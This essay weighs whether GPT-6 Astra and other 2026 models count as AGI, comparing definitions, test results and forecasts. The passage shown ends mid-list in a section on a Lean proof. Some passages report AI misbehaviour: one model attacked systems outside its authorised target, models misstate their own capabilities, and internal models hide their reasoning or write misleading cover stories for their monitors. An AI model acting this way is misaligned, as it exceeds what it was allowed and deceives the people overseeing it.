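Brockman is one of several people who have said since 2023 that AGI has arrived, some of them about models far weaker than GPT-6 Astra. They meant different things by the term. They were right under the most lenient definitions, which AI systems first met several years ago, but no existing system meets the strictest ones. For many of the definitions in between, nobody knows whether Astra qualifies, because nobody has published the test that would show whether it does.

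### From GPT-4 to o3

In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (March 2023), Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft concluded from their experiments with GPT-4 that it could reasonably count as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. Their definition required abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning from experience, at or above the human level. GPT-4 reasoned well for its time, but they acknowledged that it planned poorly and couldn't keep learning after training. It therefore did not yet meet their definition of AGI.

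Agüera y Arcas and Norvig dropped that qualification in their essay later that year. The reasoning, Agüera y Arcas told Musser, is that predicting the next word of any text takes knowledge of the world as well as of grammar, so a system that masters language can attempt an open-ended range of other things. He therefore calls language an "AGI-complete" task. Brain damage can destroy a person's speech but leave the ability to do mathematics or play chess intact, but he argues that language models have no clean division between language and reasoning.

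This definition sets almost no minimum for performance. A model that attempts everything and does most of it badly still qualifies, so an employer or a regulator would learn very little from the claim even if it is true.

In April 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that he thought OpenAI's o3 was AGI. He offered no definition and dismissed benchmarks. He suggested readers ask o3 lots of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. His standard was "I know it when I see it". Nobody else can check a test like that, and it gives too much weight to what a model does well in conversation. o3 answered hard questions impressively, but METR estimated that it had only an even chance of completing a software task that takes a person just under two hours.

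### The *Nature* comment

In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They argued that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. They started from a definition of it as a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can ...", as quoted in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

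Erika Johnson, in an article for the University of California, lists what they do not require: perfection, mastery of every task, a human way of thinking, or superintelligence. They also reject the idea of a single decisive test, and sort the evidence into three levels:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
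- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues hold that the best models have reached the first two levels. They don't require the third for AGI, because hardly any people reach it.

Their main argument is that we should judge machines by the same standard as other people, whose intelligence we judge from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. They answer most objections by finding a person, or an imaginary being, with the same limitation. To the objection that language models have no bodies, they reply that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Models invent facts, but people have false memories. Models need enormous amounts of data, but a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took one. Models don't set their own goals, but neither did the Oracle of Delphi, if we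 imagine it as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked.

The philosopher Daniel Story pointed out on Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but dismiss the requirement for physical abilities as biased towards humans. They could fix this inconsistency by limiting the definition to non-physical tasks, as Hendrycks and colleagues did.

Tim Maudlin's objection is harder to answer. He argued that considering how a machine came to behave as it does is not a bias. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but would have good reason to look more closely if they knew many people had been making convincing fakes. Engineers have spent years making language models produce the kind of text that intelligent people write, so an answer from a model is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same answer from a person. It is still some evidence,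 especially if the task is unlike anything in the model's training.

The definition also requires breadth, across "almost all cognitive tasks", while an olympiad medal shows exceptional depth in one subject. This difference hardly matters with people, because anyone who can win a medal in mathematics can also learn the route to a new office. An AI system with uneven abilities could reach expert level in ten subjects and still fail at many ordinary tasks.

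### What Brockman and Huang said about Astra

Brockman's words were more careful than the many headlines reporting that he had announced the arrival of AGI. At the press briefing for Astra's launch on 3 September 2026, he said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He predicted that in a couple of years people would look back and date AGI's creation to about this time, adding "I think it might be about this model", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). His firmest statement, "For me personally, I do think we're there", appears in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) quotes him as leaving readers to decide whether the model qualified.

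Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) interprets this as a personal belief that OpenAI has reached AGI, which leaves open whether Astra itself qualifies. OpenAI has stronger unreleased models, so the belief could be about those instead.

AGI Society wrongly attributes Brockman's "I do think we're there" to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. In that interview, before the launch, he said "we're into the AGI era now" but was vaguer about the model, and thought that the previous one, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. He also said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all".

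Reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration. According to Huxiu, Brockman replied that AGI no longer had any connection to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a mission or spiritual concept. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler quotes a report in which Brockman calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". About a week earlier, however, *TIME* had reported Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Around the same time, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company was 80% of the way there. Altman has also called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

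On Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company, and said it had been achieved. On 6 September he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", and credited Astra. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that the post did not mention the billion-dollar company. The technology analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that Astra could build such a company in theory, but that "it's a hypothetical" until one person with a model, or an AI agent alone, has done it. Huang therefore has no published evidence that Astra meets his March definition.

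Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) adds that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. It also reports that Brockman defined AGI as "systems generally smarter than humans", which contradicts AGI Society's finding that neither man specified a definition. In the accounts of the briefing, reporters use the phrase to describe OpenAI's definition and do not quote Brockman saying it. In any case, the definition is not a test, because it doesn't specify which humans the systems must outperform, or at what.

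Singling out Astra is also odd. On OpenAI's own launch page, Astra scores 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, while three of Anthropic's models score between 62.1 and 65.7. Astra does better than them on several other tests, including computer use and research mathematics. But if overall ability is what makes a system AGI, the case for calling Anthropic's models AGI is at least as strong.

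### What do critics say is missing?

Many critics think AGI must keep learning after its training ends. Stratechery's interviewer asked Brockman whether AGI needs a model that learns continuously, or whether one that writes notes to itself is enough. Brockman considers the mechanism a detail, as long as the system learns from its users and adapts to their needs. He thinks written notes have worked far better than anyone had reason to expect. Huxiu objects that Astra throws away the shorthand it invents for each game, so it doesn't build up knowledge across tasks. An experimental feature in OpenAI's coding tool should partly remedy this by letting Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session. However, no published test shows whether Astra improves at a job over several weeks, as a new employee would.

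Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks current systems are too inefficient. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to absorb the whole internet. It would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. Bach is describing something superior to a human, so a system could fall short of his standard and still be at the human level. A more modest objection is that children learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the text a model needs. Chen and colleagues' comparison with the slow chess master is a fair reply for skills the model has already learned, but not for tasks with little data, such as following the undocumented habits of a small company.

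Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus focus mainly on reliability in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply to the *Nature* comment. They describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same final ratings, but when the evidence was mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had asked a model to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

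Neither example involved Astra. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote before its release, and Halperin used GPT-5.6. On OpenAI's internal test of how often models misstate their own capabilities, the rate fell from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% for Astra. The Next Web reports that the published figure for Astra changed to 2% on launch day and later went back to 4.2%. Chen and colleagues are right that people make mistakes too, but a commenter on Daily Nous replied that a human professor can usually say where their knowledge ends, which lets others decide when to check. An average error rate doesn't measure whether a model can identify the limits of its knowledge in this way.

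Goertzel thinks AI still lacks inventiveness. He has been using Astra, and told Musser that it has no creative spark and only does faster what he could do himself. Number theory provides some evidence against this. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced the figure to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra then helped reduce it to 186. Astra also improved part of a result about unusually large gaps that had stood for more than 80 years.

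Goertzel could reply that improving a known bound is not the same as having a new idea. Quattrociocchi and colleagues made a similar point about earlier AI proofs, which they thought mostly recombined existing techniques. But most working mathematicians also spend their time improving known results with known techniques. A lack of radically new ideas is therefore a poor reason to deny that Astra equals a typical person, though it is a good reason to deny that it equals the greatest scientists.

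Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, has a broader doubt. He told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities, and that he would "eat my hat" if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He was making a prediction and did not report a particular failure. The prediction is probably correct, but matching "all" human cognitive capabilities is a stricter standard than almost any published definition sets. If physical skills count, the prediction is certainly correct, because Astra has no hands and can't tie a shoelace.

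Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that current models lack persistent goals of their own. This is hard to use as evidence about ability, because companies deliberately train models not to pursue goals that nobody gave them. In one OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards attacked systems outside its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. Astra's makers regard this as an improvement, as would an employer. The Hugging Face break-in in July suggests that models can pursue unauthorised aims for some time if their training doesn't prevent it.

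### Is the term itself the problem?

Some critics think it is a mistake to ask whether AGI has arrived. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, writing in Tech Policy Press in June 2025, call AGI a "vague signifier" whose definitions mostly suit the people trying to build it. They argue that the promise of AGI helps companies attract public money and avoid regulation, and that it makes social problems such as homelessness seem like problems for software to solve. They recommend asking anyone who promises or warns of AGI which problems that person would rather not discuss.

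Much of this is persuasive as a criticism of how executives use the word, but it is weaker as a description of the technology. Hanna and Bender describe chatbots as proficient only at predicting words from other words. Agüera y Arcas starts from the same fact and concludes that the models are general, because so many abilities are useful for predicting words. The results since 2025 favour him on this point, since a system that can improve a theorem about primes and operate design software is not narrow in any ordinary sense. But its breadth doesn't justify the promises Hanna and Bender object to.

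Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that Astra has not achieved AGI on the public evidence, because no definition or measurement is stable enough to support that judgment. Strictly, this is a reason to withhold a verdict rather than give a negative one. She also asks why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence, since care, responsibility and ethical judgment count under OpenAI's charter only if somebody pays for them.

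Quattrociocchi and colleagues defend the term AGI but say that later writers weakened it by redefining it as economically useful work, when it originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. This is accurate about the usage that began with Goertzel and Legg, but it leaves out Gubrud's earlier definition, which was partly about replacing labour. Neither side can therefore claim that its meaning is the only original one.

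The research firm Forrester disagrees with all of these critics. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* argues that independent experts keep moving the standard towards superintelligence. Its example is Marcus, who complained that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus had helped to write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but he answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet with Brundage, several of which almost nobody could do. Forrester has a point about the tasks, but using Hendrycks and colleagues' definition instead would not show that Huang was right, because nobody has published Astra's score on it.

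### Legg's "Minimal AGI"

Legg, who suggested the name AGI, distinguishes two thresholds that these arguments often conflate. A "Minimal AGI" can do the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do. Full AGI, in his usage, covers everything human minds can achieve, including the work of exceptional scientists and composers. A system therefore doesn't need to write a prize-winning novel or devise a new theory of physics to reach the lower threshold.

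Legg puts the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Since he is forecasting its arrival, he evidently doesn't think any existing system clearly qualifies. His definition sets a low bar for the quality of the work, but a system can't make up for failing at ordinary tasks by excelling at hard ones. A model that proves theorems but can't learn a colleague's preferences over a month might not qualify.

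### GPT-6 Astra against each definition

On 10 September 2026, the AGI Society, a research organisation linked to the annual AGI conference, published a comparison of Astra with many of the proposed tests for AGI. The society found no generally accepted test, and no direct evidence about Astra for several of the proposals. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, for example, it could cite only results from earlier GPT models.

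The table below does something similar for the main definitions, counting only what Astra has done. It excludes OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which came from a stronger internal model. It also excludes the solutions to ten open mathematics problems that OpenAI announced on 1 August, because Huxiu attributes them to an internal version, which may differ from the model OpenAI released.

| Definition | Evidence from Astra | Verdict | What is untested |
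|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: attempts an open-ended range of tasks | Writes, programs, proves theorems and uses ordinary software | Met, though models of 2023 also met it | Nothing that would change the verdict |
| Bubeck and colleagues: human-level reasoning, planning and learning from experience | Strong results in mathematics and unfamiliar games | Partly met | Learning over weeks |
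| Chen and colleagues: almost all cognitive tasks a human can do | Expert-level mathematics and science | Met if their three levels are the test, otherwise uncertain | A broad sample of ordinary tasks |
| Legg's Minimal AGI: what people can typically do | The same | Uncertain, and Legg's forecast suggests not yet | The same |
| Turing test | None published, though earlier GPT models passed short versions | Unknown | Every version |
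| Levels of AGI, "Competent": median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks | Many benchmark scores, few with a human baseline | Unknown | An agreed list of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks in ten domains | No published score | Probably not met | All ten domains, especially long-term memory |
| Burnell and colleagues: a profile of ten faculties | No published profile | No verdict possible, since they set no pass mark | Most faculties |
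| ARC Prize: learns any skill a human can, as efficiently | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | Shown only for small games | Open-ended and long-term skills |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | 41.4% on a test of business workflows | Not shown | Direct comparison with workers in most occupations |
| Huang in March 2026: can create a $1 billion company | None | Not shown | The whole task |
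| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | Progress on video games and formal proofs | Not shown | Most of the list, including the prize-level work |
| Metaculus's stricter question | No robotic assembly | Not met | A two-hour Turing test with images and audio |

Cowen's standard is left out because there is nothing to test. Anyone can apply it to Astra by talking to the model, but the result would hold only for that person.

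Astra clearly meets only one definition, which much weaker models met three years earlier. For most of the others, the verdict is "unknown" or "not shown", which does not mean that Astra fails them. ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop similarly wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Companies publish the benchmarks on which a new model does well, and few of those compare the model with ordinary people doing everyday tasks.

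### Which disputes are about facts?

The right experiments would settle some of these disagreements, such as whether Astra gets better at a job over several weeks, how often it makes serious mistakes without supervision, and whether it could build a company worth $1 billion.

Other disagreements are about what "AGI" means, so no experiment could settle them. Everyone accepts that Astra has no body, relies on written notes to remember things, and was trained on far more text than a person could read, but people disagree about whether such a system can be an AGI.

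To see how the two kinds of dispute get mixed up, suppose researchers list 1,000 cognitive tasks that most adults can do, and Astra does 930 of them as well as a typical adult. Of the 70 failures, 60 involve using something it learned weeks earlier. Chen and colleagues could reasonably say that 93% is "almost all", so Astra is an AGI. Legg could reply that learning on the job is a kind of thing people typically do, so a system that can't do it falls short. Walsh would need only one of the 70 failures to conclude that Astra isn't an AGI. They would all accept the test results, and testing another 1,000 tasks wouldn't bring them closer to agreement.

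Now suppose Chen had expected 930 successes before the test and Walsh had expected 600. They would then disagree about what Astra can do as well as what to call it, and the test would settle the first disagreement. Nobody has published such a test for Astra. Chen and Legg use nearly the same definition but reach different conclusions, and without test results it is impossible to tell whether they disagree about how often Astra would fail or about how many failures an AGI may have.

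## Would the arrival of AGI be noticed at the time?

Even with good test results, people might not recognise AGI when it arrived. There might be no definite moment when AI becomes AGI, most observers might not see the evidence, or people might see it and not believe it. These problems need different remedies. Better tests can't help if a company keeps its best model secret, and disclosing the model wouldn't settle whether it is AGI if the boundary between AGI and lesser systems is vague.

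### A crossing without a moment

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared progress towards AGI to a drive towards the Bay Area. "The Bay Area" is a good enough destination for someone setting out from Chicago, but it becomes less useful as the driver gets close, because the region has no agreed edge and Berkeley is a long way from San Jose. Similarly, "AGI" was an adequate term when every system was far from it.

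Suppose AI matches a typical adult at 75% of ordinary cognitive tasks, and that share rises by one percentage point a month. Someone who requires 80% for AGI will date its arrival to the fifth month, someone who requires 90% to the fifteenth, and someone who requires 99% to the twenty-fourth. Each threshold gives an exact date, but the dates are up to 19 months apart. No month looks very different from the one before, and people's sense of what is normal may shift as the systems improve.

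Even an exact threshold can produce a blurred crossing, as AI forecasting shows. Metaculus runs a tournament in which a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots, competes with ten professional forecasters. A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' scores:

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals | Did the professionals win by a statistically significant margin? |
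|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots have nearly caught up with the professionals, but it is unclear whether they are equal. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time. That doesn't prove they are equal, because the comparison could miss a small real difference. The result also depends on which bots are included. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

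Observers have therefore described much the same situation in different ways. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI had probably reached parity with skilled forecasters on its own benchmark, meaning that the two were statistically indistinguishable. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat" the best humans. Two weeks later, Wilson's headline was that the professionals had won. AGI would involve AI matching or passing humans in a great many abilities, most of them harder to score than forecasting.

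According to Huxiu's summary, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expects AGI to blend so smoothly into existing growth that people won't find a turning point even afterwards.

### Is AGI a milestone at all?

In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that it had exploded and because it changed world politics almost immediately. They expect AGI's arrival to be open to doubt and its effect on world politics to be less immediate.

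Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that even a very capable system affects the economy only as people adopt it, which can take decades. They also distinguish what a system can do from what people allow it to do. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether we let it run large experiments on people. They conclude that a company's announcement of AGI should not change anyone's plans, and that people will be able to identify AGI only in retrospect.

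This combines two claims that need separate arguments. A threshold can be easy to observe even if nothing special happens there. Water at 40°C is hardly different from water at 39°C, but a thermometer shows when it reaches 40°C. The lack of sudden effects would therefore explain why nobody notices AGI by accident, but it wouldn't show that AGI is undetectable to people looking for it.

Narayanan and Kapoor call it a category error to ask whether a system tested in a laboratory outperforms people at their jobs, because the answer depends on workplaces that the laboratory can't reproduce. If they are right, nobody could know that a system met OpenAI's work-based definition until employers had used it widely. The argument has less force against a definition based on cognitive abilities, which evaluators can test directly.

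Setting a milestone can also make sense when change is gradual. The law needs an age of majority, such as eighteen, even though people mature gradually. A government could choose a level of AI capability for similar reasons, as long as it treated the exact level as a convention.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow for one possible exception, which is AI systems that could improve themselves without limit. The effects might then be sudden, so they want early warning systems for that. But they point out that a system could be an AGI without being close to improving itself, or be close to improving itself without being an AGI. Yoshua Bengio has a similar concern about dangerous abilities. He doubts that AGI will be the next big breakthrough, because AI's abilities are so uneven, but thinks "we could well be in a world where AI already has these dangerous capabilities" (quoted in Rediff's *AGI Dream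 'Meaningless'*, 2026). Anyone worried about a particular ability should test for it directly rather than wait for a decision on whether AGI has arrived.

### Models that outsiders can't test

AGI could also arrive inside a company without the public knowing. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Employees are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

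Nuclear weapons offer a precedent for a long delay. Enrico Fermi's team produced the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, but most of the world learned that nuclear weapons were possible only when one destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI companies could keep such a secret, because hundreds of thousands of people work on the technology, mostly in private companies. Mills's report partly supports them, since so many people were willing to talk. However, a leak that a stronger model exists doesn't show how it would score on any test. Mills reports that the internal models do not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field, but that is a standard for superintelligence, and a model could fall short of it and still be an AGI.

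Outsiders can also learn about a hidden model from what it produces. An unreleased version of Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. These results are excellent evidence of mathematical ability, but they are almost no evidence of whether the models can learn an office job.

Even the companies may misjudge their own systems. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Such behaviour could make a model's abilities, as well as its intentions, harder to assess.

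Sarma and colleagues recommend that AI companies track how much of their research AI is automating, using standard measures that they could share with others if necessary. They regard the extent of this automation as the most relevant leading indicator of sudden gains. They expect companies to be reluctant, since the figures could help competitors or attract regulators. Agreements between companies, or arranged by governments, might overcome their reluctance. Otherwise, outsiders would have to infer the figures from indirect signs, which would be much less reliable.

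### Abilities discovered after release

Some abilities go unnoticed even in models that anyone can use. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to their prompts for a model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Without any change to the model itself, its score on one set of arithmetic word problems rose from 17.7% to 78.7%.

Harnesses have also had large effects on the results of much stronger models in ARC-AGI-3, as have personas in the Turing test. A failed test therefore shows only that a system failed with a particular prompt and harness. Evaluators can reduce the uncertainty by trying many combinations, but they can't prove that no better one exists.

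This also makes the arrival of AGI harder to date. Suppose a company releases a model in June, and the following March somebody finds a harness that lets it pass an agreed test for AGI. If the harness counts as part of the system, AGI arrived in March. For someone concerned about misuse, June matters more, because another user could have found the same harness earlier and kept quiet about it.

### The argument that there is no fire alarm

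People can also have plenty of evidence and still fail to act on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on AI risk since the early 2000s, made the best-known version of this argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The essay begins with a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. Those seated with two actors who pretended not to care reported it 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported it.

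If three students each had an independent 75% chance of responding, at least one would respond in about 98% of groups. Someone responded in only three of the eight groups. The usual explanation is that each student tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, and took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong.

A fire alarm lets people leave a building without looking foolish, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. It does this even though Yudkowsky considers it weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door. He predicted that nothing short of a working AGI would provide a similar shared signal for AI. Every earlier sign would be open to dispute, so people who waited for a clear signal before working on safety would wait too long.

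Part of his argument is that experts may not know how close AGI is. A researcher who can't see how to build something feels much the same whether it is fifty years away or two. Progress also depends on what the best-informed group in the world knows, which may not have reached most researchers. And people judge how hard future work will be by their present tools, although better tools often let a student do in a week what was barely possible for anyone five years earlier.

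Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other said scoring 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas. They had been much more confident that AGI was decades away, which Yudkowsky took as a sign that the longer forecast wasn't based on a detailed model of progress.

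### Were flight and fission really surprises?

As historical evidence, Yudkowsky cites Wilbur Wright, who in 1901 thought powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother achieved it. He also cites Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Both stories have a good basis but are less dramatic in context.

The "fifty years" comes from Wright's recollection in a 1908 speech in Paris. He had made the remark after a discouraging summer in which the brothers' glider produced much less lift than they had expected from published tables. That autumn they tested wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel, and by late 1902 they had a glider they could control. Someone with access to their notebooks would have had good reason to expect powered flight at least a year in advance.

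The public took much longer to accept that the Wright brothers had flown. In October 1905 Wilbur Wright flew for more than half an hour near Dayton, Ohio, but *Scientific American* was still sceptical the following January. Many people became convinced only when he flew in front of crowds in France in August 1908. Staying in the air under power is about as clear as a criterion can be, but few people had gone to see whether the Wrights met it.

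The figure for Fermi comes from a story told by the physicist Leo Szilard. Early in 1939, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said ten per cent. News of nuclear fission had reached America only weeks before. By that spring, teams in New York and Paris had detected the extra neutrons that a chain reaction needs. In August, Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt, in a letter drafted by Szilard, that a chain reaction was almost certain in the immediate future. Yudkowsky adds that Fermi later estimated that useful energy from fission was fifty years away, but admits that he has no citation, so this claim deserves little weight.

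These cases show that a leading expert can be badly wrong about the next few years and that the public may find out late. But the signs were not impossible to read, since Szilard read them correctly more than three years before the Chicago experiment. Yudkowsky chose technologies that arrived soon after a pessimistic remark. Commercial fusion power, which many physicists of the 1950s expected within decades, would suggest instead that experts can be too optimistic.

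### How has the argument held up?

Yudkowsky's central prediction has held up well. The undated FAQ *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as achievements that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI achieved them without general agreement that AGI was close. The FAQ's own example of a possible alarm is a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached that standard in 2025 with 35 points out of 42 (AI Forecast Ledger, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026), but people continued to disagree about whether AGI was close.

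Yudkowsky was less accurate about when short forecasts would stop being embarrassing. He expected people to feel able to say AGI was even ten years away only once the signs were blatant, very soon before the end. By early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, some leaders of AI laboratories were saying one to four years, and in September Brockman and Huang said that AGI had arrived. The end may be very close, but it seems at least as likely that short forecasts became respectable earlier than Yudkowsky expected. He also assumed that a working AGI would settle the matter, which the dispute over Astra suggests was too optimistic.

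Some of the essay's readers suggested ways around the problem. One pointed out that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood, and proposed that organisations rehearse their response to a sign chosen in advance, even a somewhat arbitrary one. Another suggested asking researchers what would convince them that AGI was near, or what they were confident would not happen within a given number of years, and contacting them again if any of those things happened.

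Sarma and colleagues propose something similar for governments. Their triggers for reconsidering long timelines include an AI system independently completing software projects that last several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. METR estimates that Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a week, which suggests that the first trigger may not be far off. Such triggers can work without everyone agreeing about AGI, as long as the people responsible have decided beforehand what they will do.

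### Most forecasters expected too little

The record of recent forecasts is another reason to expect a late reaction. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, a good guess was six to 18 months.

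| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
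| AI solves a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

On the two benchmarks, Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the other forecasters, but still much too cautious. He had also put only a 7% chance on AI solving such a mathematical problem by the end of 2027. He partly blames uncertainty about whether the faster improvement that began in 2024 would last. This was still unclear in early 2025, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old rate and the new one. The episode fits poorly with Karpathy's view because progress did speed up, although forecasters could not be sure of this until well after it had happened.

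Most forecasters, including Todd, were right to expect no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption. AI Forecast Ledger tracks especially bold public predictions. Of the five it had settled by August 2026, only the one about the Mathematical Olympiad was correct. The four failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen for their boldness are not a fair sample, but together with the forecasters' record they suggest that people have underestimated AI's test scores more than its effects on jobs.

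Being surprised by a result is also different from failing to notice it. Todd could identify these errors within months because the forecasts had numbers and dates. Nobody could do the same for a prediction that AI would become "generally intelligent".

### Following progress on one scale

Regular measurement can show gradual change that people would otherwise miss. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. This avoids a common problem with individual benchmarks, which stop being informative once the best models score close to 100%.

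Like any single score, the index can hide uneven abilities. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it led the index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports separate scores of 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. The overall ranking would therefore have misled anyone choosing between the two models for software engineering.

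Scores can also change after a model's release. By late October, Fable 5.1's score had risen from 164 to 166, the figure given in Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A two-point change hardly matters for following a trend, but if AGI were defined as a score of 165, it could change whether a model counted as AGI.

The index has no such threshold, and it would be hard to choose one. In Hong's tests, even the two models at the top of the index did not meet Epoch's standard for an employee. The index is therefore better at showing how fast AI is improving than when it has become good enough.

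### The Riemann hypothesis was certified in a day

A milestone with a precise criterion can be judged very quickly. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It was far too long for anyone to read, but there was a verdict by the next day.

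Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a log of his checks. According to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, all 175,187 parts of the code had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of release. Just after 19:00, an independently written checker accepted the full proof after running for about 28 minutes. The following afternoon, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed four things:

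- The statement in the code really is the Riemann hypothesis.
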